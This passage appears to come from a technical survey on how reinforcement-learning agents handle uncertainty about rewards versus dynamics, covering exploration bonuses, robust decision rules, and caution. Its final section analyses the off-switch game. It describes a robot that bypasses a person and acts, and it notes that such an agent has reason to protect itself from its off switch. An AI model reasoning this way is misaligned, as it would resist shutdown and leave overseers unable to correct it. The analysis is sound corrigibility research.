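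Under the first rule, the robot is right not to change its beliefs, since crossing tells it nothing about the designer's wishes. The bonus therefore stays at 3, and the robot keeps crossing because it scores crossing at 7.5 and not crossing at 5. Each crossing loses half a point on average, and 5 points if the designer minds.

Under the second rule, the bonus shrinks as expected in theory, but only because the robot mistakes the designed reward for the true one. Ma and Lee describe a similar failure when an agent holds a wrong prior with high confidence. In their example, an agent with two options starts out nearly certain about the worse one, so it has little uncertainty to make it explore. With high probability, it keeps choosing badly for an unlimited number of steps.

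A constant reward can also make the robot certain too quickly. Ma and Lee show that a prior in which the agent estimates the noise from its own data can fail when rewards don't vary, because the measured uncertainty may drop to zero. A designed reward of exactly 9 for every crossing is one such case.

Under the third rule, the robot stops after 35 crossings because the bonus has run out, and it has learned nothing about what the designer wants. If the designer never minded the crossings, stopping is also a mistake, because the robot gives up 4 points on every later trip.

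Another drawback of a bonus based on the posterior standard deviation is that it grows with the stakes. If the robot thinks a crossing is equally likely to be worth −991 or 1,000, the mean is still 4.5, but the standard deviation is 995.5, and a bonus of two-thirds of that is about 664. The bonus therefore draws the robot most strongly to the actions where a mistake about the designer's wishes would do the most harm.

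A Bayes-adaptive agent with the correct likelihood would not make this error. It would work out that crossing the flower bed wouldn't change its beliefs, and then compare 4.5 with 5. Optimism is only a shortcut. Its bonus depends on how much the agent doesn't know, whereas the benefit of a visit depends on how much the agent would learn from it. The agent is uncertain about both the bridge and the flower bed, but only visiting the bridge would reduce its uncertainty.

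One remedy is to scale the bonus by the chance of learning something. If the designer watches and reacts to one crossing in a hundred, a bonus of 3 becomes 0.03. A crossing then looks worth 4.53, so the robot stays on the known route.

### Why an optimistic agent doesn't press the button

Optimism can also keep an agent from taking the action that would reveal its reward. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts near the left end. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it can see that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty.

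An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it collects the small one, which is nearer. It doesn't observe the reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. Pressing the button appears only to add a penalty, so the agent keeps collecting the small coin without pressing it. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent can't discover this unless it presses the button at least once.

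More frequent rewards elsewhere don't solve the problem. In a variant that Parisi and colleagues describe, every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still goes to the small coin, because reaching it ends the penalties sooner.

Posterior sampling, another popular method, has the same weakness. The agent draws one world at random from its posterior and acts as if that world were real. In the flower bed example, it would cross on about half its trips, whenever it drew a world where crossing is worth 9. It would never accept a penalty to ask the designer, because it always acts as if it already knows the answer.

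An agent rewarded for expected information can choose a penalised but informative action, but Parisi and colleagues note that keeping the exact beliefs this requires can be intractable even in small problems. Their method, Directed-E², separates exploration from the estimates of value. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the lowest count is too small for the time that has passed, the agent heads for that state to try that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. The agent therefore presses the button eventually. It is certain to find the best policy in the long run only if it can observe every reward under some circumstances.

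### When some rewards stay hidden

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* extends MBIE-EB to cases where the agent may never see some rewards. In a monitored decision process, a monitor shows or hides the environment's rewards and has its own states, actions and rewards. For example, the agent might receive a monitor reward of −0.2 for asking to see the environment's reward. The agent tries to maximise the sum of environment and monitor rewards, including those it doesn't see.

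If some rewards never become visible, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy. The paper therefore sets a *minimax* goal, in which the agent should do as well as possible assuming that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value. In the paper's example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see. It should take the gold, even though the left path may lead to a treasure chest.

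The algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, adds three things to the original. It gives each unknown a separate bonus:

R̃(s, a) = R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ + R̄ᵐ + βᵐ/√Nᵐ + β/√N

The letters e and m stand for environment and monitor. The three bonuses differ in what makes them shrink.

| Bonus | What the agent doesn't know | When the count rises |
|---|---|---|
| βᵉ/√Nᵉ | The environment's reward | The agent takes the action and sees the reward |
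| βᵐ/√Nᵐ | The monitor's reward, such as the penalty for asking | The agent takes the monitor action |
| β/√N | The transitions | The agent takes the action, whether or not it sees the reward |

These counts would show that the robot on the flower bed had learned about the dynamics of crossing but nothing about the reward. But separate bonuses alone wouldn't change its behaviour. Nᵉ would never rise, so the first bonus would never shrink and the robot would keep crossing, as it does under the first rule in the flower bed table.

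The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about any environment reward the agent has never seen. While Nᵉ is zero, the agent plans with the lowest possible reward instead of R̄ᵉ + βᵉ/√Nᵉ, but keeps the other two bonuses. If the lowest possible reward for a crossing is 0, the robot returns to the known route once the bonuses for the transitions and the monitor are small enough.

Pessimism can set in too early, however. If the designer reacts to only one crossing in twenty, the robot will probably see no reaction the first time and may never cross again. The algorithm deals with this by running a second learner whose only aim is to see rewards that the agent hasn't yet observed. For each combination of state and action, this learner calculates the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible after N failures:

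highest plausible chance = 1 − exp(−c / N)

The constant c sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, the chance is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The second learner plans as if its reward were this chance plus a bonus for unfamiliar transitions.

This keeps the agent from exploring forever. Each time it visits a crossing and fails to see the reward, it gains evidence that the reward isn't visible, though it may never learn what the crossing is worth. The agent alternates between episodes in which it tries to see rewards and episodes in which it tries to earn them, and the share spent trying to see rewards falls over time.

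### The guarantee and the tests

The paper proves that, with suitable settings and high probability, the agent comes within ε of the minimax goal on all but about

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that the agent can see at all. The bound applies even if some rewards never become visible. If the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a reward, the bound is 100 times as large as when it always sees it. This matches Young's result for prediction problems. The paper includes a lower bound, in a simpler setting, which shows that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

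One test uses a grid called Bottleneck. A treasure chest gives a reward of 1, some gold bars give 0.1 and a snake gives −10. Several other cells give −10, but the agent never sees those rewards. A button switches on the monitor, which reveals the remaining rewards but carries a penalty of 0.2 per step. Averaged over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest while avoiding the snake and the cells with hidden rewards. It succeeded even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, though it took much longer. When the agent knew in advance how the 5% monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

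Directed-E² kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. Its initial guesses about those rewards were random, and nothing it observed could correct the guesses. If the guesses start at the lowest possible reward instead, Directed-E² also reaches the minimax goal in the long run, so its failure is partly due to the random initialisation.

Removing the additions from Monitored MBIE-EB shows what each one does. Plain MBIE-EB matched the full algorithm when every reward was observable, but when some rewards were hidden, it visited those cells endlessly. A version with pessimism but no second learner succeeded when the monitor always worked, because one visit showed whether a reward was observable. With the 5% monitor, this version stopped visiting cells whose rewards it could have observed with more visits.

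Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Directed-E² on 43 of a further 48 benchmarks from Parisi and colleagues, and about as well on the other five. The agent can eventually see every reward in those benchmarks, so they test how fast it explores. The evidence for pessimism comes mainly from Bottleneck, where the hidden cells are exactly as bad as the agent assumes. Avoiding them would not have helped if they had been harmless.

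Monitored MBIE-EB protects an agent when the monitor hides the environment's reward, but it assumes that the monitor never replaces that reward with another number. Parisi and colleagues' framework makes the same assumption, partly to rule out monitors that always show zero. A designed reward can violate this assumption even if nobody intends to deceive the agent. If the monitor shows the designed 9 for crossing the flower bed, Nᵉ rises to 1, pessimism ends after a single crossing, and the robot becomes confident that crossing is worth 9.

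The agent also has to take an action to see its reward. Even when it asks the monitor, it learns the reward for a crossing only by crossing. This doesn't matter much in a small simulated grid, but it does when a single visit causes irreversible damage. The counts also limit the algorithm to environments with few enough states to list, and the paper suggests using approximate counts to extend it.

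### Turning transition uncertainty into reward uncertainty

When the agent does see true rewards, merging the two uncertainties can make the problem easier. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives a general way to do this, starting from an algorithm for tasks where the agent knows the transitions and is unsure only about the rewards. If the transitions are also unknown, the agent plans with its mean transition probabilities as if they were exact, and widens its beliefs about the rewards to compensate.

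The widened belief about each reward is a normal distribution with the original mean. In an episode of L steps, the variance at step l is at most

[ 3.6² · (ν² + 1) + (L − l)² ] / n

where n is the number of visits and ν measures the noise in the observed rewards. The first term comes from uncertainty about the reward. The second replaces uncertainty about the transitions. It depends on the number of steps left because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect every later reward, and each average reward lies between 0 and 1.

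Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, averaged over the agent's beliefs, the best achievable value is at least as high after the change as before it. The agent therefore stays optimistic enough to test transitions it is unsure of. Any upper bound on an algorithm's regret under the changed beliefs also holds for the original problem. For their algorithm, VAPOR, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps whether or not the transitions are known, but it is larger by a factor of L when they are unknown.

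The proof assumes that the agent's prior beliefs about different rewards are independent, and likewise for transitions. It also assumes that each reward the agent receives equals the true average reward plus random noise that averages to zero. Because of this second assumption, both terms can be divided by the same visit count, n. In a ten-step task with ν = 1, the two terms at the first step are about 26 and 81, so after 100 visits the limit on the variance is about 1.1. If the agent saw only where it ended up on each visit, the second term alone would shrink, and the variance could still be about 27. An agent that still divided both terms by 100 would be overconfident about what the designer wants.

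One example shows why an agent shouldn't ignore uncertainty about rewards when it explores. A chain of L states ends in a reward that is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each step along the chain has a tiny penalty. The agent can also leave the chain at any point for a reward of zero. Going to the end is worth less on average than leaving, so an agent that plans with the mean reward never goes there. An agent that chooses at random between continuing and leaving needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach the end, which is about a million for L = 20. VAPOR goes straight to the end in the first episode and learns the reward there. If the reward is +1, it can collect it in every later episode.

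A simplified version of VAPOR, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward predictors, also works at a larger scale. On 57 Atari games, it reached the peak performance of a comparable agent in about half as many frames. In these games the score serves as the true reward, and the agent sees it throughout.

### Exploring for someone who will label the results

Exploring in response to reward uncertainty can also help when the agent receives no rewards, if a person later judges what it found. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. The agent fits a reward model that gives the preferred clips higher total rewards, then trains on that model.

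Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same answers, starting each from different random values. Their method, RUNE, rewards the agent with

mean of the three predictions + βₜ · standard deviation of the three predictions

The reward models tend to give different predictions for behaviour that the teacher has rarely judged. By seeking out this behaviour, the agent produces clips that the reward models can learn a lot from once the teacher labels them. The factor βₜ shrinks steadily during training, so the agent increasingly follows their mean prediction.

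Liang and colleagues tested RUNE, combined with the existing preference-based method PEBBLE, on simulated robot-arm tasks. The table shows the share of successful attempts at the end of training.

| Task | Teacher's answers | PEBBLE alone | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

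RUNE also gave larger gains than three other exploration methods, including one that rewards disagreement among models of the *dynamics*. This suggests that measuring reward uncertainty separately can help when the next evidence will be a judgement about reward. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and for unlocking a door the standard deviation was at least 0.4 with either method. The teacher was a program that always answered according to the true reward, so the tests don't show how well RUNE works when people make mistakes or answer late.

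A single labelled clip of the robot crossing the flower bed could settle whether the designer minds. But suppose the designer does mind, and labels clips only after all ten trips. A robot whose bonus stays at 3 until then crosses ten times and gets 0 instead of 50. If it had crossed once and then taken the known route, it would have collected 45 and given the designer the same evidence. To avoid the nine extra crossings, the robot has to drop the bonus as soon as it has recorded a clip, without waiting for the label.

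## Why does merging the two make an agent cautious where the reward is known?

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by subtracting a penalty from an action's estimated value. This makes sense when a mistake could do serious harm and the agent can't learn more before acting. But if the penalty depends on the total spread of the forecast, the agent also avoids safe experiments and random outcomes whose odds it knows exactly.

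Suppose a first trip along the noisy route, over the bridge or through the flower bed now yields 0 or 12 with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both 6. The known route is still worth 5. One robot subtracts half the total standard deviation from each route's mean. A second robot subtracts half of only the standard deviation that comes from reward uncertainty.

| Route | Mean | Score with a penalty on all spread | Score with a penalty on reward uncertainty |
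|---|---|---|---|
| Known route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Noisy route | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Bridge | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Flower bed | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The first robot stays on the known route in every case and collects 50 over ten trips. The noisy route would have given it 60 on average. With the bridge, it could have crossed once and then chosen the better route, for a total of 120 if the bridge is sound and 45 if it is broken, or 82.5 on average. The robot knows what the designer wants in both cases, so avoiding the noisy route and the bridge doesn't make it any less likely to act against the designer's wishes.

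The second robot avoids only the flower bed. This also lowers its average reward, since always crossing the bed would average 60. Asking first is better than either avoiding the bed or always crossing it, and averages 84 after subtracting 1 for the question.

A penalty on all spread does less damage if the robot applies it to whole ten-trip plans. The total for the noisy route has a standard deviation of only about 19, so the plan scores 50.5, just above the known route's 50. Crossing the bridge once and then choosing scores 63.75. But a robot that subtracted 0.6 of the standard deviation instead of 0.5 would avoid the noisy route again. Planning this way is also hard. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding the policy with the highest mean total reward under a limit on its variance is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can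 solve every case in a reasonable time.

### When the designer dislikes risk

A designer may dislike noise. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and the designer values each trip at the square root of what it earns. The noisy route is then worth 1.73 on average and the known route 2.24, so a robot that maximises the expected true reward takes the known route even with no penalty for uncertainty.

Not every dislike of risk fits this pattern. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average utility, cannot capture some preferences about risk that many people have. For a designer with such preferences, a penalty on the spread itself may be appropriate. The size of that penalty depends on what the designer wants, so the robot has to learn it from the designer and can't deduce it from how noisy the route is.

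Irreversible trials are another reason for caution. If a broken bridge drops the robot into the river, the robot can't switch to the known route afterwards. Crossing then yields either 120 or 0, for an average of 60 instead of 82.5. If the designer also loses 30 by replacing the robot, the average falls to 45 and the robot should stay on the known route. Ordinary planning gives this answer as long as the model includes the river and the price of a new robot.

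### Rules for acting on many possible rewards

A penalty on the standard deviation treats good and bad surprises alike. Other rules work directly with the possible reward functions. In terms of a policy's visitation frequencies f and a reward vector r, four common ones are:

- *Worst case*, or maximin: choose the f whose lowest value r·f, over all the possible r, is highest.
- *Minimax regret*: choose the f whose largest shortfall is smallest. The shortfall under r is maxᵍ r·g − r·f, where g is the best policy for that r.
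- *Percentile*: choose the f with the highest guaranteed value y, where r·f must be at least y with some chosen probability, such as 90%. In finance, this is called value at risk.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR): choose the f with the highest average value over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%.

The first two rules need only a set of possible rewards, while the other two need a posterior. The table applies all four rules to the flower bed, with the percentile set at 90% and CVaR at the worst 10%. The robot makes ten trips and can't ask.

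| Rule | Crossings if there is a 50% chance that the designer minds | Crossings if the chance is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 10 | 10 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 6 | 6 |
| Percentile | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR | 0 | 0 |

With six crossings, the robot falls short by 30 if the designer minds and by 28 if they don't. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule don't use the probabilities, so their answers don't change in the last column.

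The percentile rule does switch to always crossing, because this now yields 120 with a probability of 92%. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) lists the rule's high-confidence lower bound on the true return as an advantage. But the bound doesn't cover the other 8% of cases, so the robot would still cross every time even if each crossing were worth −1,000 to a designer who minds. CVaR includes those cases. They make up four-fifths of the worst tenth, so a crossing averages only 2.4 there, and the robot stays on the known route.

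Chen and Bowling propose a related family of rules, called *k-of-N*, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. The agent imagines drawing N models from its posterior and judges a policy by its average value on the k models where it does worst. If k equals N, this is the ordinary mean. Keeping k at 1 and raising N moves the rule towards the worst case, and when k and N are both large, the rule approximates CVaR. With an 8% chance that the designer minds, a crossing is worth 5.2 under 1-of-10 and 2.3 under 1-of-20, so the robot crosses under the first rule and stays away under the second.

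Regan and Boutilier compared the worst-case and minimax-regret rules in small random tasks with 50 unknown rewards. The agent knew only bounds on each reward and could ask a simulated user whether a reward was above some value. Minimax regret produced policies much closer to the best policy for the true reward than the worst-case rule did. When the agent also chose its questions according to how often the relevant policies took each action, it found an optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. The bounds were still about two-thirds of their original width, because most of the unknown rewards did not affect the decision.

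### Why the worst case excludes good surprises

Suppose a robot finds a strange object that is worth −1 or 1,000 with equal probability, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Under the worst-case rule, the robot compares −1 with 0 and leaves the object alone. It would do the same if the better outcome were worth a million, because the rule ignores that outcome.

The Lavaland robot would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava because its posterior includes reward functions that make each one terrible.

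Minimax regret does count missed opportunities. The robot could lose 1,000 by leaving the object but only 1 by taking it, so it almost always takes the object. But the rule still doesn't distinguish gold from lava. If an unfamiliar tile could be worth anything from −20 to 20 and going around it is worth 0, the robot minimizes its maximum regret by entering the tile half the time.

The worst case can also be hard to define. If the posterior is a normal distribution, rewards have no lower limit, so a worst-case analysis makes no sense, as Chen and Bowling point out. An agent can instead take the worst of a finite number of samples, but its caution then depends on how many it draws. If its belief about a crossing has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 6, the worst of 10 samples averages about −3 and the worst of 1,000 about −13.

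### One worst case or one for every step

A path may pass through several places with uncertain rewards. The agent can look for the single reward function that is worst for the whole path, or take the worst reward separately at every step. In an appendix on their Lavaland planner, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the two options as

whole path: choose the path that maximises min_w Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)

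each step: choose the path that maximises Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ)

where φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at step t, and w ranges over samples from the posterior.

Suppose the designer objects to the robot trampling only one kind of flower, either roses or tulips, and the robot doesn't know which. Trampling that kind loses 10. The short path crosses one bed of each, and a detour loses 15. If the robot considers the worst case over the whole path, the short path loses at most 10, so the robot takes it. If it considers the worst case at each step, it counts a loss of 10 for the roses and another 10 for the tulips, so it takes the detour, even though no designer it considers possible objects to both.

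Despite this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the step-by-step version avoided lava much more reliably. They suspect this was because their posterior was approximate. For the whole-path version to work well, a single sample has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain. If each sample has a 10% chance of containing the worst case for any one terrain, independently of the others, there is only about a 5% chance that any of 50 samples covers three terrains together. The step-by-step version only needs each terrain's worst case to appear in some sample, and there is about a 98% chance that all three do. Its extra caution therefore compensated for having too few samples.

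The same choice arises for dynamics. According to Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), formulations that build robustness into every step of planning can amount to assuming that the transition model changes randomly at each time step. A robot that assumed this would prepare for the bridge to break on the tenth trip even after nine successful crossings.

### Why rewards need a shared zero and scale

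A transition probability of 0.6 means the same thing in every model the agent considers, but rewards have no fixed units. As Grand-Clément notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which policies are optimal. Each possible true reward can therefore be written in many equivalent ways, and a rule that compares numbers across reward functions may give different answers depending on which version it uses.

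On a single trip, crossing the flower bed is worth 12 if the designer doesn't mind and 0 if they do. The known route is worth 5 either way. The table includes rewritten versions of only the reward function for a designer who minds, and the known route is better than crossing in all of them.

| Version of the "minds" function | Crossing | Known route | Highest mean | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
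| Original | 0 | 5 | Cross | Known route | Cross |
| Doubled | 0 | 10 | Known route | Known route | Known route |
| Raised by 10 | 10 | 15 | Cross | Cross | Cross |

Doubling one function gives it more weight in the average, so comparing means requires a shared scale. Adding a constant to one function raises both options' means equally, so it doesn't change which is higher. The same is true of regret, which compares options within each reward function before comparing across functions. The worst-case rule depends on each function's zero as well as its scale. After the change in the last row, the lowest possible value is 10 for crossing and 5 for the known route, so the robot crosses.

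Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studies this problem for averages. Expected expected utility takes the expectation over outcomes for each utility function, then averages the results over the possible utility functions. Boutilier notes that decisions made this way depend on exactly how the utility functions are represented, and uses the basic axioms of decision theory to work out when the average leads to sensible decisions.

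Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same problem for the worst case, using two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂. If the feature designer subtracts φ₂ from both, the second action has a reward of zero under every w. The agent then chooses the second action unless the first is better under every w in the posterior. The zero point of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary, so it is a poor reason to prefer an action.

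In the flower bed example, setting the value of the known route to zero makes crossing worth 7 or −5. The worst case is −5, so the robot stays on the known route. Setting the value of crossing to zero instead makes the known route worth −7 or 5, so the robot crosses. The reference point acts as a default that the robot leaves only if the alternative is better under every candidate reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

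- With the initial state set to zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely.
- With the average feature counts from training set to zero, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have experienced in training.
- With a normalising constant for each w, the robot compares a path with the other paths available under the same w.

The second worked best in their comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually still find a path like the ones from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

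In principle, an agent can fix the zero and the scale by giving each of two outcomes a value that is the same under every candidate reward. For example, it could set doing nothing to 0 and one extra dollar to 1. But this assumes that a dollar matters equally to a designer who cares about flowers and one who doesn't.

Uncertainty about dynamics doesn't cause this problem because a single reward function applies to every candidate model. If the robot doubles all the payoffs on the bridge or adds 10 to each trip, including trips on the known route, the worst case is still a broken bridge, and the robot makes the same choice.

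### What each rule takes to compute

Reward uncertainty is often easier to plan with, because it leaves a policy's visitation frequencies unchanged.

| Rule | Only rewards are uncertain | Transitions are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Plan with the mean reward | NP-hard with as few as two fixed models |
| Worst case | Polynomial time for suitable sets | NP-hard in general, but tractable if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions |
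| Percentile | Efficient for normal distributions, NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general, with an approximation for well-observed transitions |

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, analysed the percentile rule for both kinds of uncertainty. The efficient case has known dynamics and a normal, or Gaussian, distribution over rewards with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so it also has a normal distribution. The level that it reaches with a probability of 90% is

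r̄·f − 1.28 · √(fᵀΣf)

The second term is 1.28 times the standard deviation of the policy's value. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) write out the resulting problem in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*. It is a *second-order cone program*, which commercial software can solve efficiently.

The covariance matrix can also represent a preference that applies in many places. Suppose the robot's belief about a crossing has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. If the same unknown preference applies to all ten trips, crossing every time has a guaranteed level of 60 − 12.8 = 47.2, so the known route is better. If the ten trips cross different flower beds and the robot's beliefs about them are independent, the guaranteed level is about 56 and the robot crosses.

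This formula fails for general reward distributions. Delage and Mannor proved that the percentile problem is NP-hard for them, even when the dynamics are known. The contrast therefore depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on which quantity is uncertain.

When transitions are uncertain and the agent's beliefs about them are Dirichlet, Delage and Mannor have the agent maximise a second-order approximation of its expected return. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that the approximation's error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations for the least-tried action, so the agent needs data on every action before it can rely on the approximation.

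The two kinds of uncertainty differ more when the objective is the mean return. An agent unsure between two reward functions can average them and plan once. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a proof that the corresponding problem with two fixed transition models is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the model is redrawn at every step, but the same assumption made the agent undervalue a state it would either leave at once or never leave.

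*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) studies the worst case when only a limited number of parameters depart from their expected values. The general problem can be intractable, but an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain and the uncertainty set has a common shape. Minimax regret over rewards is harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was feasible only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

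These results can change if the agent is not allowed to randomise. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) proves that worst-case planning is then strongly NP-hard, even with two stages and uncertainty only about rewards. The problem is harder still when transitions are uncertain. With only two allowed deviations, deciding whether any policy can guarantee a positive reward is already NP-hard.

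### Learning when to be cautious

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) applies Chen and Bowling's k-of-N rule to a learned belief about rewards. As in RUNE, disagreement among neural networks represents reward uncertainty. Here, the networks are trained to predict rewards in familiar situations. The agent isn't told which actions or states are safe. In each of many rounds, it draws N of the networks, finds the k that predict the lowest total reward for its current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of those k predictions.

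In the first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh represents asking for help and always gives 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and receives no further rewards. A good policy would ask for help, but an agent that simply trusted a network's predictions did so for less than 2% of the clothing images.

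The table gives the share of images for which the most cautious agent, 1-of-20, asked for help. In one version, the agent planned for all the new images together, and in the other, for one image at a time.

| Images | Planning for all images together | Planning for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 3–6% across all agents | 68% |

When the agent plans for one image, it can use the reward functions that are worst for that image, but when it plans for many, it has to use those that are worst on average, as in the whole-path version of the Lavaland planner. In the one-image version, the letters the agent didn't ask for help with mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". The caution did little harm on familiar digits, where every agent classified at least 96.9% correctly and the most cautious ones asked for help less than 2% of the time.

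In two other image tasks, the cautious action is less obvious. In one, naming a higher digit earns more when correct but loses more when wrong, so the cautious choice is a low digit. The more cautious agents chose lower digits on clothing images. In the other, a signal shows whether help is available, and asking when it isn't available gives the worst reward. The cautious agents asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't.

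The agents learned this caution from data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that help always gives a small reward. With 10% of the data, lowering k increased requests for help even more than it did with the full set.

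The last task is a simulated two-lane road on which the agent earns 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space off the road and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the less cautious agents kept driving at almost full speed, while the more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer of them. Some networks had generalised the penalty for collisions beside the road to collisions on it, and the k-of-N rule gave those networks more influence.

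Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transitions, so its caution in all these tasks depends only on reward uncertainty. With enough data, the networks all learn the average reward of a noisy action, so this agent would take the noisy route. The method doesn't apply to the bridge if the designer rewards reaching the far side. If the designer rewards *trying* to cross, uncertainty about the bridge's condition counts as reward uncertainty, and the agent avoids a bridge that it could have tested.

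The networks also all learn from the same reward values, so their predictions share a zero and scale. But those values come from a designed reward, and if it was already wrong in training, all the networks learn the same error and the agent shows no caution. The method therefore detects only situations where the designed reward is hard to extrapolate, though it could be wrong in others too.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow makes the road look unfamiliar, so the networks' predictions may differ and the car may slow down. But snow also makes the car take longer to stop, which is a change in the dynamics. The researchers expect that handling uncertain transitions would mean searching over policies that depend on the whole history of states, since a car that has just skidded has evidence about how it will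 brake next time. Under reward uncertainty alone, the present state is enough, because driving without feedback reveals nothing new about the reward.

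## When should the agent ask or defer to a person?

A cautious robot stays off the flower bed even when the designer doesn't mind. Asking first avoids this unnecessary caution but takes up the person's time, so the robot needs a way to judge whether an answer is worth that time. It also needs to decide when to *defer*, which means letting a person decide, or waiting for their answer, before acting.

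### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a single action. Its worth to the person is U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0

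A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait gets the better of E[U] and 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is a *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Here, the person's decision reveals whether U is positive. Δ is never negative, and is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could have either sign.

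In the original ten-trip example, crossing the flower bed every time is worth either 40 more or 50 less than the known route, with equal probability. Without an answer, the robot stays on the known route. An answer gives it a one-half chance of gaining 40, so Δ is 20, the difference between the earlier totals of 70 and 50 before subtracting 1 for asking.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

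Δ = σ · d(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where d is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is about 0.40. Raising the mean to 1 lowers it to 0.24 − 0.16, or about 0.08, because the robot now expects the person to agree with it most of the time. Raising the standard deviation to 2 as well brings Δ back to about 0.40.

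### When the person is part of the environment

This result requires the person's choice to depend on what the action is worth. Suppose the robot instead models the choice as a random event, with a fixed probability p of permission that has nothing to do with U. Waiting is then worth

p · E[U] + (1 − p) · 0

The value of deferring lies between E[U] and 0, so deferring is never strictly better than both acting immediately and switching off, whatever p is.

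Two robots each believe that U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Both expect permission 84% of the time, which is how often a rational person would give it under this belief. The first robot knows that the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. It values waiting at 1.08 and acting at 1, so it waits. The second has learned the 84% as a transition probability, like the chance of finding a gate open. It values waiting at only 0.84, so it bypasses the person and acts.

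The two robots predict equally well how often the person will press the switch, so more data on that frequency would not correct the second robot. That robot does not connect the person's choice to the value of the action.

For a normal belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two effects:

Δ = σ² · E[slope of π] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and a correction is a choice that goes against the robot's own best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow better actions. The second is what it would lose if corrections came at random. For the rational person, the terms are 0.24 and 0.16, as before. For a random event, the slope is zero and Δ is −0.16.

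An agent that treats people's reactions only as part of the environment's dynamics may be uncertain about the true reward, but it doesn't expect to learn anything about that reward from a person who switches it off. It therefore has the same reason to protect itself from its off switch as from a lightning strike.

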